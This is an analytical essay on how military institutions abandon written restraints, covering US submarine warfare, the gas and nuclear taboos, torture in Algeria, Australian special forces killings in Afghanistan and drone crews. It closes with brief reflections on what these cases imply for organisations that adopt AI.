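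The US Navy waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan without changing its written rules. *Execute Against Japan* (Holwitt, 2009) describes how the first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorising unrestricted warfare, because the practice was illegal. When the navy reissued its instructions on maritime warfare in April 1944, they still forbade it. One captain recalled that submariners had prepared for "an ethical war" as they conceived it. Most readily accepted unrestricted warfare, and their leaders set no limits on it.

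The navy removed captains who lacked aggression and celebrated aggressive ones. The most admired was Dudley Morton of the *Wahoo*. After sinking a transport in January 1943, his crew fired on its boats and survivors, many of whom were Indian prisoners of war. The navy gave Morton a medal for the patrol. By 1945 American submarines had sunk 1,113 merchant ships, and Holwitt counts 27,000 dead among Japan's 122,000 merchant sailors. The blockade also spread hunger through Japan.

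A code that stays on paper while the institution rewards something else is what we would expect from premise 4. But the order of events does not fit a simple account of power corrupting an institution. The navy dropped its rule almost two years before it had a decisive weapon. American torpedoes did not work reliably until October 1943. Its leaders' expectation that submarines would matter in a war with Japan was enough to make the navy drop the rule.

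### Why the armies left gas in storage

Sherry cautiously reports an account that Roosevelt's commanders approved using poison gas on Iwo Jima and that the president refused. American marines landed there in February 1945, three weeks before the Tokyo raid. The enemy, the hatred and the wish to save American lives were the same in both cases. Japan could do little to retaliate with gas against American cities. Arnold had also considered gas and ordered tests of chemicals to kill the Japanese rice crop, but nothing came of either idea.

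*The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Richard Price, 1997) explains the restraint on gas through the history of its prohibition. In 1899, before any army had a useful gas shell, diplomats at The Hague banned shells whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. Germany released chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, and the other armies followed. The ban had failed, but it had set gas apart from other weapons, so people saw its use as a breach rather than one more way of killing. The Geneva Protocol renewed the prohibition in 1925, and governments came to treat abstention as a mark of a civilised state. The United States had not ratified the Protocol, so it had no treaty duty to abstain, but in 1943 Roosevelt declared that civilised opinion had outlawed gas and that his country would never use it first.

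The exceptions show that restraint in using gas depended partly on fear of retaliation, and that the stigma against it was real but narrow. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, both against armies that could not retaliate with gas. Germany refrained from using gas on the battlefield but murdered millions of prisoners in gas chambers.

Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) offers a rival explanation and tests it on bombing, submarines and gas. Legro argues that a service's beliefs about the right way to fight predicted its conduct better than treaties or the balance of power. Bomber forces and submarine fleets had built their identity on weapons that led towards attacks on civilians, while most army officers saw gas as a nuisance that slowed an advance. The US Chemical Warfare Service wanted a larger role, but no general was counting on gas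 to win an independent service, as Arnold was counting on the B-29. Legro explains well why few officers pressed for gas, but Price is more convincing on Iwo Jima, where, if the account is right, commanders asked to use it and the president refused.

### Nuclear weapons after Nagasaki

The atomic bombs of August 1945 were part of the same campaign as the fire raids, and Arnold had spared a few cities so that the bombs would have undamaged targets. Restraint tightened after they were used. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, President Harry Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority, and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible. In 1946 Congress gave custody of the bombs to a civilian commission.

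Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) traces American decisions about using nuclear weapons from 1945 to the Gulf War of 1991. She argues that deterrence cannot fully explain why American leaders held back, mainly because they did so even when their opponent had no nuclear weapons, as in Korea and Vietnam. She finds that the taboo restrained leaders in three ways. They feared public and foreign opinion, some of them personally thought the weapons abhorrent, and in time most came to believe that a civilised country does not use them. In 1953 Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo had to end, which suggests they found it an obstacle. By 1991 American planners hardly treated nuclear use against Iraq as an option.

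Sceptics point out that there were usually other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In Korea the United States had few bombs to spare and few good targets for them, and both there and in Vietnam a strike risked drawing in the Soviet Union. T.V. Paul instead describes a tradition of non-use, which leaders keep because breaking it would damage their reputation and set a precedent for others. Tannenwald can accept that all these reasons mattered, but her case is strongest where leaders discussed the moral or political consequences before anyone had settled whether the weapons would be militarily useful.

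Even while the United States refrained from using nuclear weapons, it planned to use them against cities. LeMay ran Strategic Air Command from 1948 to 1957, and his crews trained constantly to destroy Soviet cities. Daniel Ellsberg, who was a Pentagon consultant in 1961, later recalled a Joint Chiefs estimate from that year that their war plan would kill some 275 million people in the Soviet Union and China within hours.

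### How deep the nuclear taboo runs

Surveys suggest that the American public is less attached to the taboo than Tannenwald's account implies. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) had Americans read an invented news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The government could destroy it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, about 39% did, and at 45% a slight majority did. This suggests that many respondents did not regard nuclear weapons as forbidden.

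Sagan and Valentino (2017) then recreated the choice of 1945 in a hypothetical war with Iran. Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can either march on Tehran and lose 20,000 more American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on Mashhad, Iran's second city, and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb, and 48% still did when it would kill two million Iranians. Support was higher, at around 67%, for a conventional attack on the city that would also kill 100,000, so respondents did feel some aversion to the nuclear weapon itself. When a compromise peace was an option, support for the nuclear strike fell to about 40%.

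Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino later ran similar experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that Americans were not unusual. But people's answers depend on how the survey is worded. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery (2020) reran the Iranian scenario with conventional bombing. Support fell when they prompted respondents to think about law and ethics, and most people said it was wrong to target civilians. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found less support for nuclear use among people who had read in detail what it does to its victims.

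An online respondent also has no staff, no allies and no responsibility for the result. Reid Pauly (2018) examined records of Cold War crisis games played by American officials and officers, and found that the players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than survey respondents were. So the taboo may be stronger inside the institution than outside it. If so, it depends heavily on who serves there and how they learn the job, and a president who wanted to break it might have public support.

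### Where restraint held

Fear of retaliation alone does not explain why the United States firebombed Japan in 1945 but did not use gas, since Japan could not have retaliated in kind against either. Still, the threat of retaliation makes a rule against a weapon much easier to keep. Italy used gas against Ethiopia and Japan used it against China, and neither victim could respond in kind.

Having a clear line mattered more. Thomas Schelling observed that "no gas" is a simple rule that enemies can keep without talking, while "some gas" invites argument about how much and where. A single gas shell or atomic bomb would have crossed such a line. Conventional bombing had no similar line, so a crew could aim at a factory, then at the same factory by radar, then at the rail yard beside it, without anyone having to announce at any step that the policy had changed.

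Publicity does little by itself, but it restrains an institution when someone whose good opinion it needs is ready to object. The *New York Times* reported on its front page in May 1945 that a million Japanese might have died in the firebombing, and hardly anyone complained. After Dresden, by contrast, a news report that the Allies had adopted terror bombing alarmed air force headquarters, because Americans might object to such bombing in Germany. When Truman hinted in November 1950 that he might use atomic bombs in Korea, the British prime minister flew to Washington.

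Routine kept the bombing going. Crews flew week after week, careers depended on the results, and stopping would have required a decision that nobody was eager to make. Nuclear crews also had a routine, but they only rehearsed, and every actual use needed the president's order. LeMay needed no such order to firebomb Tokyo, and he notified Arnold only the day before.

Premise 4 is therefore too broad. Decisive weapons loosened restraint where a military service could escalate by small steps on its own authority and needed results to protect its standing. Restraint held or grew stronger where first use would cross a recognised line, which made it a decision for the head of government. The evidence is thin, because most of it comes from one country and these conditions tended to occur together. The restraint that survived was also more about particular weapons than about the people they kill.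 The firebombing of Tokyo killed about as many people in one night as the bomb on Hiroshima, but no comparable taboo developed against incendiaries.

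## Counterinsurgency: how abuse becomes an accepted custom

Counterinsurgency, in which a state fights an armed movement that lives among civilians, ordinarily escalates by small steps. A patrol decides on the spot whom to stop, hold or shoot, and no head of government hears about it. The army usually has far more firepower than the insurgents, but it often doesn't know who they are. In *Torture of terrorists?*, the historian Raphaëlle Branche (2007) describes how French conscripts in Algeria came to fear that a shepherd boy might be a lookout, an old man might be reporting their movements, or a woman gathering food might be supplying guerrillas in the mountains.

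Soldiers in this position have complete power over the people they capture. Journalists are far away, and the unit's own report may be the only record of a raid. Success is also hard to measure because there is no front line to advance, so American commanders in Vietnam counted bodies. Between December 1968 and May 1969, the Ninth Infantry Division reported killing 10,899 of the enemy in the Mekong Delta but recovered only 748 weapons. An internal military investigation later estimated that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties. The division's commander, Julian Ewell, went on to a higher command. When Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, surveyed generals who had served in Vietnam, 61% of those who replied said that units often inflated the count. The greater danger is that a unit under pressure to raise its count will kill people it would otherwise have spared.

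### Torture in Algeria

France had ruled Algeria since 1830 and regarded it as part of France. On 1 November 1954 the National Liberation Front (FLN) began attacking soldiers and civilians, and the war lasted until independence in 1962. The French government called the war a police matter and accepted only in 1961 that the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war applied in some cases. French law and the army's rules for conduct outside combat prohibited torture. Branche found no written order that openly authorised it.

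In January 1957 the government gave General Jacques Massu's paratroopers police powers in Algiers, where the FLN was planting bombs in cafés. That spring, officers received a text defending harsh interrogation, probably written by the paratroopers' chaplain and Lieutenant-Colonel Roger Trinquier. It relied on clear-cut cases, such as a terrorist who knows where the next bomb is. But the argument soon covered far more people. As long as the FLN existed there would be a next bomb, so anything a member knew was urgent, and a villager who had once fed a guerrilla might know a member. Robert Lacoste, the minister in charge of Algeria, held that in some cases "strict compliance with the law may become a crime". According to Branche, suspected members of bombing networks were a tiny minority of the victims. Far more were civilians whom soldiers suspected of sheltering or supplying fighters, or just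 of having seen them.

Vague orders helped torture spread. General Raoul Salan, the commander-in-chief, recommended carrying off a few villagers by helicopter, some of them chosen at random, and wanted interrogations to be "as vigorous as possible". After an outcry in France in 1957, another general prohibited any procedure that would mark a prisoner permanently in body or mind. Some officers complained that nobody would give them clear instructions. Their men settled on water, electric shocks and hanging prisoners by their bound limbs, and they also committed rape. The unspoken rule was to leave no lasting marks, and men who broke it often killed the victim. An officer could therefore claim to have obeyed the prohibition while his men tortured people every day.

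Small intelligence teams, each under an officer, did most of the work. The men were mainly conscripts who learned on the spot. One asked the questions, another interpreted, another took notes and another poured the water, so each had a part and all of them watched one another. The army later set up special units, the Operational Protection Detachments, for the most important prisoners. Branche thinks group pressure and the anxiety of guerrilla war are enough to explain why ordinary men took part, without assuming they had been brutally conditioned.

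The most common instrument of torture was the portable generator that powered field telephones and radios. Troops already carried it on operations, and Branche thinks it also appealed to men who wanted to believe their violence was rational, because they could adjust the current and did not have to touch the prisoner. The retired American officer Lou DiMarco recounts in *Losing the Moral Compass* (2006) that some officers tried the shocks on themselves to learn how severe they were. He points out that this taught them little about what a prisoner feels when a captor controls everything and may never stop.

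In December 1959 the minister for the armed forces banned torture by water, electricity and the hoist, but soldiers went on using all three. A few commanders punished individual torturers, but no minister resigned over torture and no military leader was punished for it. Massu said in 2000 that the army should have acted differently. He also recalled that ministers visited his division regularly and never told him to ease off.

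Branche and DiMarco disagree about the purpose of the torture. DiMarco treats it as a way to gather intelligence, which brought some tactical success but helped lose the war because it turned Algerians against France and much of the French public against the army. Branche argues that intelligence was largely a pretext, and that the army tortured individuals to show their families and villages who held power. On her account, the war exposed the values of colonial rule more than it changed the army's values.

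There is evidence for this view. The police in Algeria routinely tortured suspects before the paratroopers took over, and in 1945 French forces killed thousands of Algerians after a riot at Sétif. But the chaplain's 1957 text suggests that the army was also changing. He would not have written a moral defence of torture if everyone had already accepted it, and the army would not have needed to set up special units for torture if it had always used it on this scale.

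### The army's new task and the revolts of 1958 and 1961

Many officers had come to Algeria from Indochina, where they had lost a war to communist guerrillas in 1954. They concluded that a modern army fights for the population's allegiance. This doctrine of *guerre révolutionnaire* never became official, but officers spread it through friendships and articles. The army took on schools, clinics and local government, and forced nearly a quarter of Algerians from their homes, many of them into camps. It also mistook the FLN, a nationalist movement, for part of world communism. One leading theorist said the army's real duty was to halt communism and the decadence of the West.

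Officers who believed they were saving Western civilisation could hardly let politicians decide which wars to fight, as Huntington's objective control requires. On 13 May 1958, European settlers who feared that a new government would negotiate with the FLN stormed the government building in Algiers. Massu took charge of a "committee of public safety", Salan called for Charles de Gaulle to take power, and paratroopers seized Corsica. The threat of a landing in Paris brought down the Fourth Republic. De Gaulle then disappointed these officers by offering Algerians a vote on independence. In April 1961 four retired generals, including Salan and his successor Maurice Challe, seized Algiers, but most of the army refused to follow them and the revolt collapsed within days.

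DiMarco connects the 1961 revolt to torture. He argues that officers who had learned that the end justifies any means against a prisoner applied the same logic to their own government. He doesn't demonstrate this, and the careers of the leading officers fit it poorly. Salan's career does fit, since he called for vigorous interrogation and joined both revolts. But Massu, whose men tortured on a huge scale, stayed out of the 1961 revolt and later held high command. Challe led the 1961 revolt, although in 1959 he had declared that fighters in the army's internment centres were equivalent to soldiers of an enemy army, which was a step towards treating them lawfully.

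Torture and revolt seem more likely to have had a common cause. Officers justified both by the belief that the army must not be defeated again, and many also felt bound by promises to the settlers and to Algerians who had fought for France. Torture may still have contributed to the revolt, because it accustomed officers to breaking the law with their superiors' protection. In 1957 paratroopers captured Larbi Ben M'hidi, the FLN's leader in Algiers, and the army announced that he had killed himself. General Paul Aussaresses later admitted to hanging him. Branche observes that by the time of the killing, the soldiers had largely freed themselves from civilian supervision.

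### Who leaves and what spreads

In the Harper's interview *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy*, the political scientist Darius Rejali argues that when an organisation uses torture, many decent professionals leave in disgust, and those who stay create a culture of impunity. In Algeria, for example, General Jacques de Bollardière asked to give up his command in 1957 and was detained for 60 days for publicly criticising the army's methods. Paul Teitgen, the senior police official in Algiers, whom the Germans had tortured during the Second World War, resigned the same year. Departures like these can make an institution harsher even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

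Skilled work also decays, because patient interrogation and the recruiting of informants look like a waste of effort to people who have a quicker method. Rejali says that the French gained the upper hand in Algiers only after Colonel Yves Godard replaced Aussaresses and relied on informants. (Godard later joined the 1961 revolt, so a preference for skilled police work did not guarantee loyalty either.)

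Methods then spread to other organisations. American soldiers learned a water torture in the Philippines around 1902, and police at home were soon using it. Chicago detectives used electrical methods from Vietnam to torture Black suspects in the 1970s and 1980s. Their commander, Jon Burge, had been a military policeman in Vietnam. Methods also spread between agencies that work side by side. In Iraq and Afghanistan, soldiers reported copying CIA officers, who had looser rules. An interrogator who believes that torture works feels foolish using slow methods while a colleague from another agency gets the credit.

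The journalist Elio Gaspari saw the army that ruled Brazil in the 1970s dividing into "combatants", who tortured, and "bureaucrats", who maintained ordinary discipline. Eventually the combatants refused to take orders from the bureaucrats, and the generals decided they had to get rid of the torturers to save the army.

Rejali draws these patterns from cases in which torture took hold, so they don't show how often torture has these effects. Nobody has counted the resignations and compared them with those in similar agencies that did not torture. Rejali also describes how American police tortured suspects for three or four decades in the early twentieth century, until firm leadership, medical inspection and punishment for small violations stopped most of it in the 1940s and 1950s.

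### Australian special forces in Afghanistan

The best evidence on how such a custom forms comes from Australia. In 2016 the military's inspector-general appointed Paul Brereton, a judge and army reserve general, to investigate rumours of war crimes by special forces in Afghanistan. His inquiry took evidence from 423 witnesses. In November 2020 it reported credible information that Australian soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents. None of the incidents involved a disputed decision in the heat of battle, and many of the dead were prisoners. Brereton identified 25 soldiers as alleged perpetrators or accessories.

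The inquiry's standard of "credible information" is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the inquiry could use hearsay, which a criminal court would usually exclude. Its findings about individuals are therefore allegations, not convictions. They are better evidence about the culture than about any one person, because many witnesses independently described the same habits.

Whetham wrote the part of the inquiry's report that tries to explain why soldiers killed people when they knew it was murder. He drew on the work of the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets, who had interviewed soldiers in confidence about the culture of the special forces. He also used a theory by the criminologists Grasmick and Green, who held that people follow a rule because they believe in it, because their peers would disapprove if they broke it, or because they fear punishment. All three restraints failed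 in the Australian task group.

**Moral commitment.** The soldiers thought some rules were wrong, and occasionally they had a good case. The rules of engagement prohibited warning shots, but when a small child walked towards a discarded rocket-propelled grenade, soldiers who could lawfully have shot the child apparently fired warning shots instead. This was the right thing to do, but it also taught them that good soldiers sometimes break rules.

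The soldiers most hated the rule they called "catch and release". They would risk their lives to capture a man they believed was an insurgent, and within days the authorities would let him go for lack of evidence. The policy made sense, since unjust detention creates new insurgents, but to the soldiers it looked as if headquarters did not care whether they lived.

Some Australian soldiers planted a grenade, a radio or a rifle on a captive so that the authorities would hold him longer. The use of these "throwdowns", as the soldiers called them, was limited and discreet in 2008 but became widespread over the following years. Reports recorded that everyone was following the rules, although soldiers on the ground were following different ones. Afghan forces working alongside the Australians executed some prisoners because they expected the coalition to release them, and some Australians sympathised.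 Others preferred a wanted man to open fire, because they could then lawfully kill him and avoid the problem of detaining him.

Finally, soldiers placed throwdowns beside people they had killed. Whetham infers this last step, writing that "it can be imagined" how an established habit came to serve the new purpose. Brereton thought throwdowns probably began differently, when soldiers who had shot someone in good faith found that the person was unarmed and wanted to avoid questions. Both accounts begin with a lie to get around a troublesome procedure and end with the concealment of murder. At each step, soldiers only had to accept something slightly worse than what their unit already did.

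**Peers' disapproval.** The special forces knew that the government preferred them to other troops, and they thought ordinary rules were for ordinary soldiers. Alcohol was forbidden, but their base had a pub, the Fat Lady's Arms, supplied through the military's own system. A sergeant with ten tours had seen soldiers of every rank drinking. All this taught newcomers that some rules were optional for people like them, though it does not lead directly to murder.

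Success came to mean killing, as higher command looked for enemy killed and some soldiers kept their own tally. Whetham links the deaths of two prisoners to a wish to raise the total on a tally board from 18 to 20. On some rotations, a newcomer who had not yet killed anyone had to shoot a prisoner to be accepted. Some men received medals even though their conduct had distressed their colleagues, and one soldier said that only the recipient's name was correct in a citation. Many of these soldiers came to fear their peers' disapproval for following the rules rather than for breaking them.

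**Fear of punishment.** Patrol commanders, who were corporals and sergeants, held the power in the field. While they cleared a compound, the officer above them usually waited at a lookout point and saw little. Some soldiers deliberately kept junior officers ignorant. An officer whom the men rejected could lose his special forces career, and Crompvoets heard that anyone who reported the killings would be ostracized and face revenge.

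Outside scrutiny failed too. Staff officers dismissed complaints from village elders and the Red Cross as Taliban propaganda or attempts to get compensation. One investigation into the shooting of a detainee took a year because the task group resisted it. When lawyers at a higher headquarters tightened the rules of engagement, the units became "more creative" in how they wrote up incidents, with help from their own legal officers. Much of this protection was well meant, because commanders believed they were sparing exhausted men from petty inquiries, but it ended up protecting men who had committed murder.

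A few people resisted. One troop commander refused to let his men shoot at people they took for Taliban lookouts. His men turned against him, and his superiors apparently didn't support him. Whetham adds in a footnote that nobody reported any incidents from that deployment.

### The courts and the British inquiry

Six years after Brereton's report, no Australian court has convicted anyone of these killings. The Office of the Special Investigator, in *Former Australian soldier arrested over alleged war crimes* (2026), reported in April that it and the federal police had opened 53 investigations. They had closed 39 of them for lack of evidence, and ten were continuing. (The match with the 39 alleged killings is a coincidence.)

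Two former soldiers face trial. Oliver Schulz is accused of shooting an Afghan man in a wheat field in 2012. He pleaded not guilty in October 2025, as the Associated Press reported in *Australian Accused of Afghanistan War Crime Pleads Not Guilty* (2025), and his trial is listed for February 2027. Ben Roberts-Smith, one of the country's most decorated soldiers, was charged in April 2026 with five counts of the war crime of murder. He is on bail, and his next hearing is on 8 December 2026, according to the federal prosecution service's *Attorney-General (Cth) v Benjamin Roberts-Smith* (2026). In an October interview reported in The Queenslander's *‘Didn’t bloody murder’* (2026), he denied killing civilians. He had earlier sued newspapers over such allegations and lost. According to TRIAL International's *Ben Roberts-Smith* (2026), a judge found in 2023 that the newspapers had proved the allegations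 true, and an appeal court agreed in 2025. Those were civil courts, which require only that a claim be more likely true than false.

British special forces face similar allegations about the same years. A public inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior judge, is examining deaths in raids between mid-2010 and mid-2013. Dawn's *Ex-officer tells inquiry UK military committed ‘war crimes’ in Afghanistan* reports that a senior officer at special forces headquarters testified that the number of detainees killed had made him suspicious as early as 2011. The military police investigated, but an expert commissioned by the inquiry found their work poorly led and short of resources, according to the inquiry's announcement, *Independent Report finds serious failings in Royal Military Police investigation into Afghanistan*.

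The inquiry planned a full year of hearings for 2026. Its experts are comparing photographs of the dead with the soldiers' official accounts. The *Inquiry Newsletter Update March 2026* says they are also checking whether the same weapon appears at several raids, which would suggest that soldiers carried it to plant. They will also compare the number of dead with the number of weapons found, as the mismatch between those numbers had raised suspicion in the Mekong Delta. In August, Solicitors Journal's *Witness IIA126 v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026) reported that a former senior officer's legal challenge over the inquiry's most secret hearings was still unresolved.

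Premise 5 is that nobody notices or reverses the change in time. In Australia insiders did notice, and two successive heads of the army, both from the special forces, started the inquiry and kept it going. But the correction came too late for the victims, because the killings had apparently already peaked in 2012 and 2013.

### Bad apples

Armies often blame a few bad soldiers for such crimes. *Afghanistan*, from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that when a British court martial convicted Sergeant Alexander Blackman of murdering a wounded insurgent, the defence ministry was keen to present the case as isolated. An appeal court later reduced the conviction to manslaughter. If a few men cause the abuse, it should appear when they arrive and stop when they leave, whereas abuse that comes from custom should grow over time and draw in newcomers.

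Some of the Australian evidence points to individuals. One witness said everyone knew which patrols did most of the killing, because the same names kept coming up. Research also links antisocial traits to wartime atrocities, and Whetham could not tell whether special forces selection removed men with these traits or concentrated them. But he found nothing to suggest that the deployment began with the murder of detainees. Conduct got worse over several years, and newcomers had to prove themselves by killing.

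This doesn't settle the question, because the force was small and the same men kept returning. A few dangerous patrol commanders who gained influence with each tour could produce the same pattern. However, they could not have created the rest of the system alone, such as the lawyers who polished reports and the officers who recommended the medals. A small group may well have committed most of the killings, but the killings continued because of the institution's operative values.

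The British inquiry could strengthen this conclusion if it finds that British soldiers also killed detainees and planted weapons. Two forces that selected their men separately would then have developed the same practices. The comparison would still be imperfect, since the two forces fought in the same coalition and could have learned from each other.

### Does fighting the weak corrupt the strong?

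In *The Transformation of War* (1991), the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld offered a more general explanation, arguing that a strong army that fights a weak enemy for long enough will decay. Because the army's survival is not at stake, it cannot claim necessity, so killing looks cruel and getting killed looks foolish. Discipline suffers whether soldiers keep the rules and see comrades die for nothing or break them and become criminals.

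Australian soldiers' anger at "catch and release" fits this well. Whetham also quotes a description of patrols that reported many deaths without facing "a two-sided contest". But weak forces commit atrocities too. The FLN was far weaker than the French when it massacred settlers and Algerian rivals. The timing of torture in Algeria also fits van Creveld's theory poorly. Its simple version predicts that torture should have grown with the army's superiority, but systematic torture spread in 1957, when the army feared it was losing. By 1960 the army had almost destroyed the FLN's ability to fight, and the government had banned the worst methods. The ban did not end them, and without yearly figures nobody can say whether torture declined.

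Van Creveld himself admired one exception, the British army in Northern Ireland. Its soldiers shot dead 13 unarmed civilians on a single day in January 1972, but the army later became much more restrained. By his count, the security forces lost about three people for every terrorist they killed. The army accepted such losses for decades rather than use its full strength. Superior strength therefore seems to tempt armies constantly, and whether an army gives in depends on what its leaders reward and who can hold it to account.

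### What superior capability caused

In Afghanistan, superior capability in the form of helicopters, armoured vehicles and drones let a small force raid villages year after year at times of its own choosing. Helicopters also created a new kind of suspect, the "squirter", a person who ran when one landed. At first soldiers could not shoot an unarmed runner, but the practice changed without anyone needing to repeal that rule. Shooting became acceptable if the runner might be heading for hidden weapons. In the end, by Whetham's account, running was enough to get even women and children killed, and reports described the dead as "tactically manoeuvring".

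But the troop commander whose deployment produced no reported incidents belonged to the same force, so the equipment alone did not make soldiers murder prisoners. Governments chose the detention policy and kept sending special forces on a mission that became increasingly routine and that many of the soldiers found pointless. Repeated tours wore the men out, and one soldier said he could see them slowing down after four months. Senior officers chose what to count and whom to honour. In Algeria, the police were already using torture before the war began, and colonial rule had lasted a century. Superior capability was probably necessary for abuse on this scale, but these other causes did more to determine how soldiers used it.

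The cases therefore give limited support to premise 4, that decisive capability tends to move operative values away from restraint. They also involve men who were often exhausted, frightened or angry, and who faced their victims in person. No machine made any of their judgements. An organisation that adopts AI may have none of that fear or fatigue, so we should not expect it to repeat what happened in Algeria.

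Other parts of the process could recur without any physical danger. Soldiers planted weapons because they felt sure of a man's guilt but could not prove it. An AI system that marks someone as a probable insurgent could widen this gap between certainty and proof, since its users may trust a score that no court would accept. Wherever results are easy to count, people can also start pursuing the count instead of the original purpose. And a unit that writes the only report of its actions can claim for years to follow its code while breaking it, whether its members are in an Afghan compound or at a screen on another continent.

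## Remote warfare: how killing without physical risk changed air forces and the CIA

Remote warfare is the use of force by people far from the target and in no physical danger from it. Its best-known form is the armed drone. A crew near the war zone launches a Predator, or the larger Reaper, and hands control by satellite to a pilot and a sensor operator, who usually sit in a cabin on an American base. The pilot flies the aircraft and fires its missiles, while the sensor operator aims the camera and guides each missile with a laser. Neither of them risks being ambushed, so they do not have the fear that helped turn soldiers in Algeria against their prisoners.

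People who worry about drones often claim together that distance makes crews callous, that it changes what an air force honours, and that it changes what an institution is prepared to do. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agency could start killing far more people even if all its pilots hated the work.

### Are drone crews callous?

In 2010 the ethicists Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est suggested that drone operators who had played video games throughout their teens might see little difference between a game and a strike. If so, crews would rarely hesitate or question an order, and would feel little afterwards.

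Campo, a lieutenant colonel in the US Air Force, tested this idea in *Distance in War* by interviewing more than 100 Predator and Reaper crew members who had killed people. Nearly three-quarters reported an emotional response to their first kill, and about a third reported negative emotions. Nearly a quarter had mixed feelings about a single strike, most often satisfaction at having protected troops on the ground and distress at having taken a life. About 4% were so averse to killing that they took steps to avoid it, and half of those hid this from their superiors. Everyone he interviewed rejected the comparison with a video game.

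Campo had no comparison group, so he could not say whether drone crews feel less than snipers or fighter pilots do. People are also unlikely to tell a fellow officer that killing feels like a game. His most useful finding is how 22 people said they responded when they were told to strike and something about the target felt wrong. They delayed, asked questions and recommended or demanded a different course, and all of them believed that civilians would probably have died otherwise.

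These are their own accounts, and people may remember the strikes they stopped better than the ones they should have stopped. In February 2010 a Predator crew followed three vehicles for hours in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. An American strike then killed 23 civilians, and the army's investigation blamed inaccurate and unprofessional reporting by the drone crew. Rauch and Ansari recount in *Waging War from Remote Cubicles* that the crew then noticed women and children among the survivors. The sensor operator was concerned enough about civilians to say he would not be comfortable shooting at them, but he had recognised them too late.

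Studies of post-traumatic stress are harder to interpret. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators, about half of those approached, and found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10 to 18% of military personnel returning from deployment. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) surveyed 715 people who had witnessed at least one traumatic event on screen and found that 6.15% had such symptoms.

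Other studies have mixed results. *Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues) reviews research that mostly finds more psychological symptoms among drone crews than among the crews of manned aircraft. But it also cites a study of Air Force medical records in which drone pilots had fewer diagnosed problems than people in other Air Force jobs. Pilots have a reason to avoid a diagnosis, because it can stop them from flying. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that average levels of depression and anxiety among 41 Israeli drone operators were well below the diagnostic thresholds.

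Many soldiers develop post-traumatic stress disorder after fearing for their own lives, which drone crews have no reason to do, so a low rate among crews doesn't show that they are callous. The causes of their distress are better evidence of whether they are. In the 2019 survey, operators who felt they shared responsibility for the injury or death of bystanders were more likely to have symptoms.

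*A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel* (Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar finding among about 370 drone personnel. The study examined moral injury, the lasting harm people suffer when they do, witness or fail to prevent something they believe is wrong. Moral injury was most closely associated with events that involved noncombatants or a sense of responsibility. People who saw the victims only as dots on a screen would not show this pattern. The researchers also suggest that those with the worst experiences may be more likely to leave, in which case surveys of serving crews would miss some of the people the work troubles most.

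Wayne Phelps, a retired Marine officer, drew on hundreds of interviews for his book *On Killing Remotely*. In *The Psychological Tolls and Moral Hazards of Drone Warfare*, The Intercept's review of the book, an intelligence analyst describes how his team watched one man around the clock for six months. The analyst, also a father, saw the man walk his children to school each day and had no doubt that he was a good father. When the time came to kill him, it was hard. Another operator wished the target were "just a guy in a car that we didn't know", because "those shots are easy". *The Distance Paradox*, a study of the Royal Air Force's Reaper crews, also discusses how watching targets this closely makes them human again.

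The simple video game hypothesis is therefore wrong about most crews. But crews can watch a person closely on a screen and still misunderstand what he is doing. In August 2021 an American crew watched Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker in Kabul, for several hours, saw him load water containers into his car, and thought he was preparing a bombing. Their missile killed him and nine other civilians, including children.

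An institution can also remove crews' closeness to their targets. To make the work easier on crews, Phelps suggests using more technical language about targets and having one person watch a target's daily life while someone else fires. This would probably reduce distress, but the person who fired would know nothing about the target's children or what he usually carried in his car. Campo's crew members intervened because they had formed their own picture of the situation. If an air force treats crews' unease only as a medical problem, it may lose one of the limits on its use of force.

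### What the Air Force honours

Caitlin Lee, who has studied the Predator drone's early history, argues that the Air Force's culture both helped and hindered it. She disputes the natural assumption that an air force run by pilots resisted the drone from the start, much as naval officers had resisted the steam cruiser Wampanoag. In the mid-1990s General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force's chief of staff and a former fighter pilot, competed with the army for control of the Predator and won. He also insisted that qualified pilots fly it.

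But the Air Force did not honour the people who flew the drone. According to Norrholm and colleagues, the service flew five drone combat patrols a day in 2004 and 65 in 2014. During those years many pilots saw a drone assignment as the end of a career. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2014 that promotion boards had usually promoted drone pilots at below-average rates. The US Navy's new gunnery quickly raised the standing of gunnery officers after 1902, but a decade of constant drone combat did much less for the standing of drone pilots.

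Rauch and Ansari studied the private diaries of 43 people in the Air Force's drone programme, interviewed the writers, visited a base and read thousands of documents. Many of the writers no longer knew whether they were soldiers, because they had no "skin in the game". They went from a strike to a family dinner within an hour, and the war had no end date and often no clear purpose. They also had to judge the age and sex of people on a screen while lawyers advised them. One diarist understood the programme to count any male over 12 as a combatant, and was ashamed of this. When the writers asked for help with their doubts, their superiors told them to toughen up.

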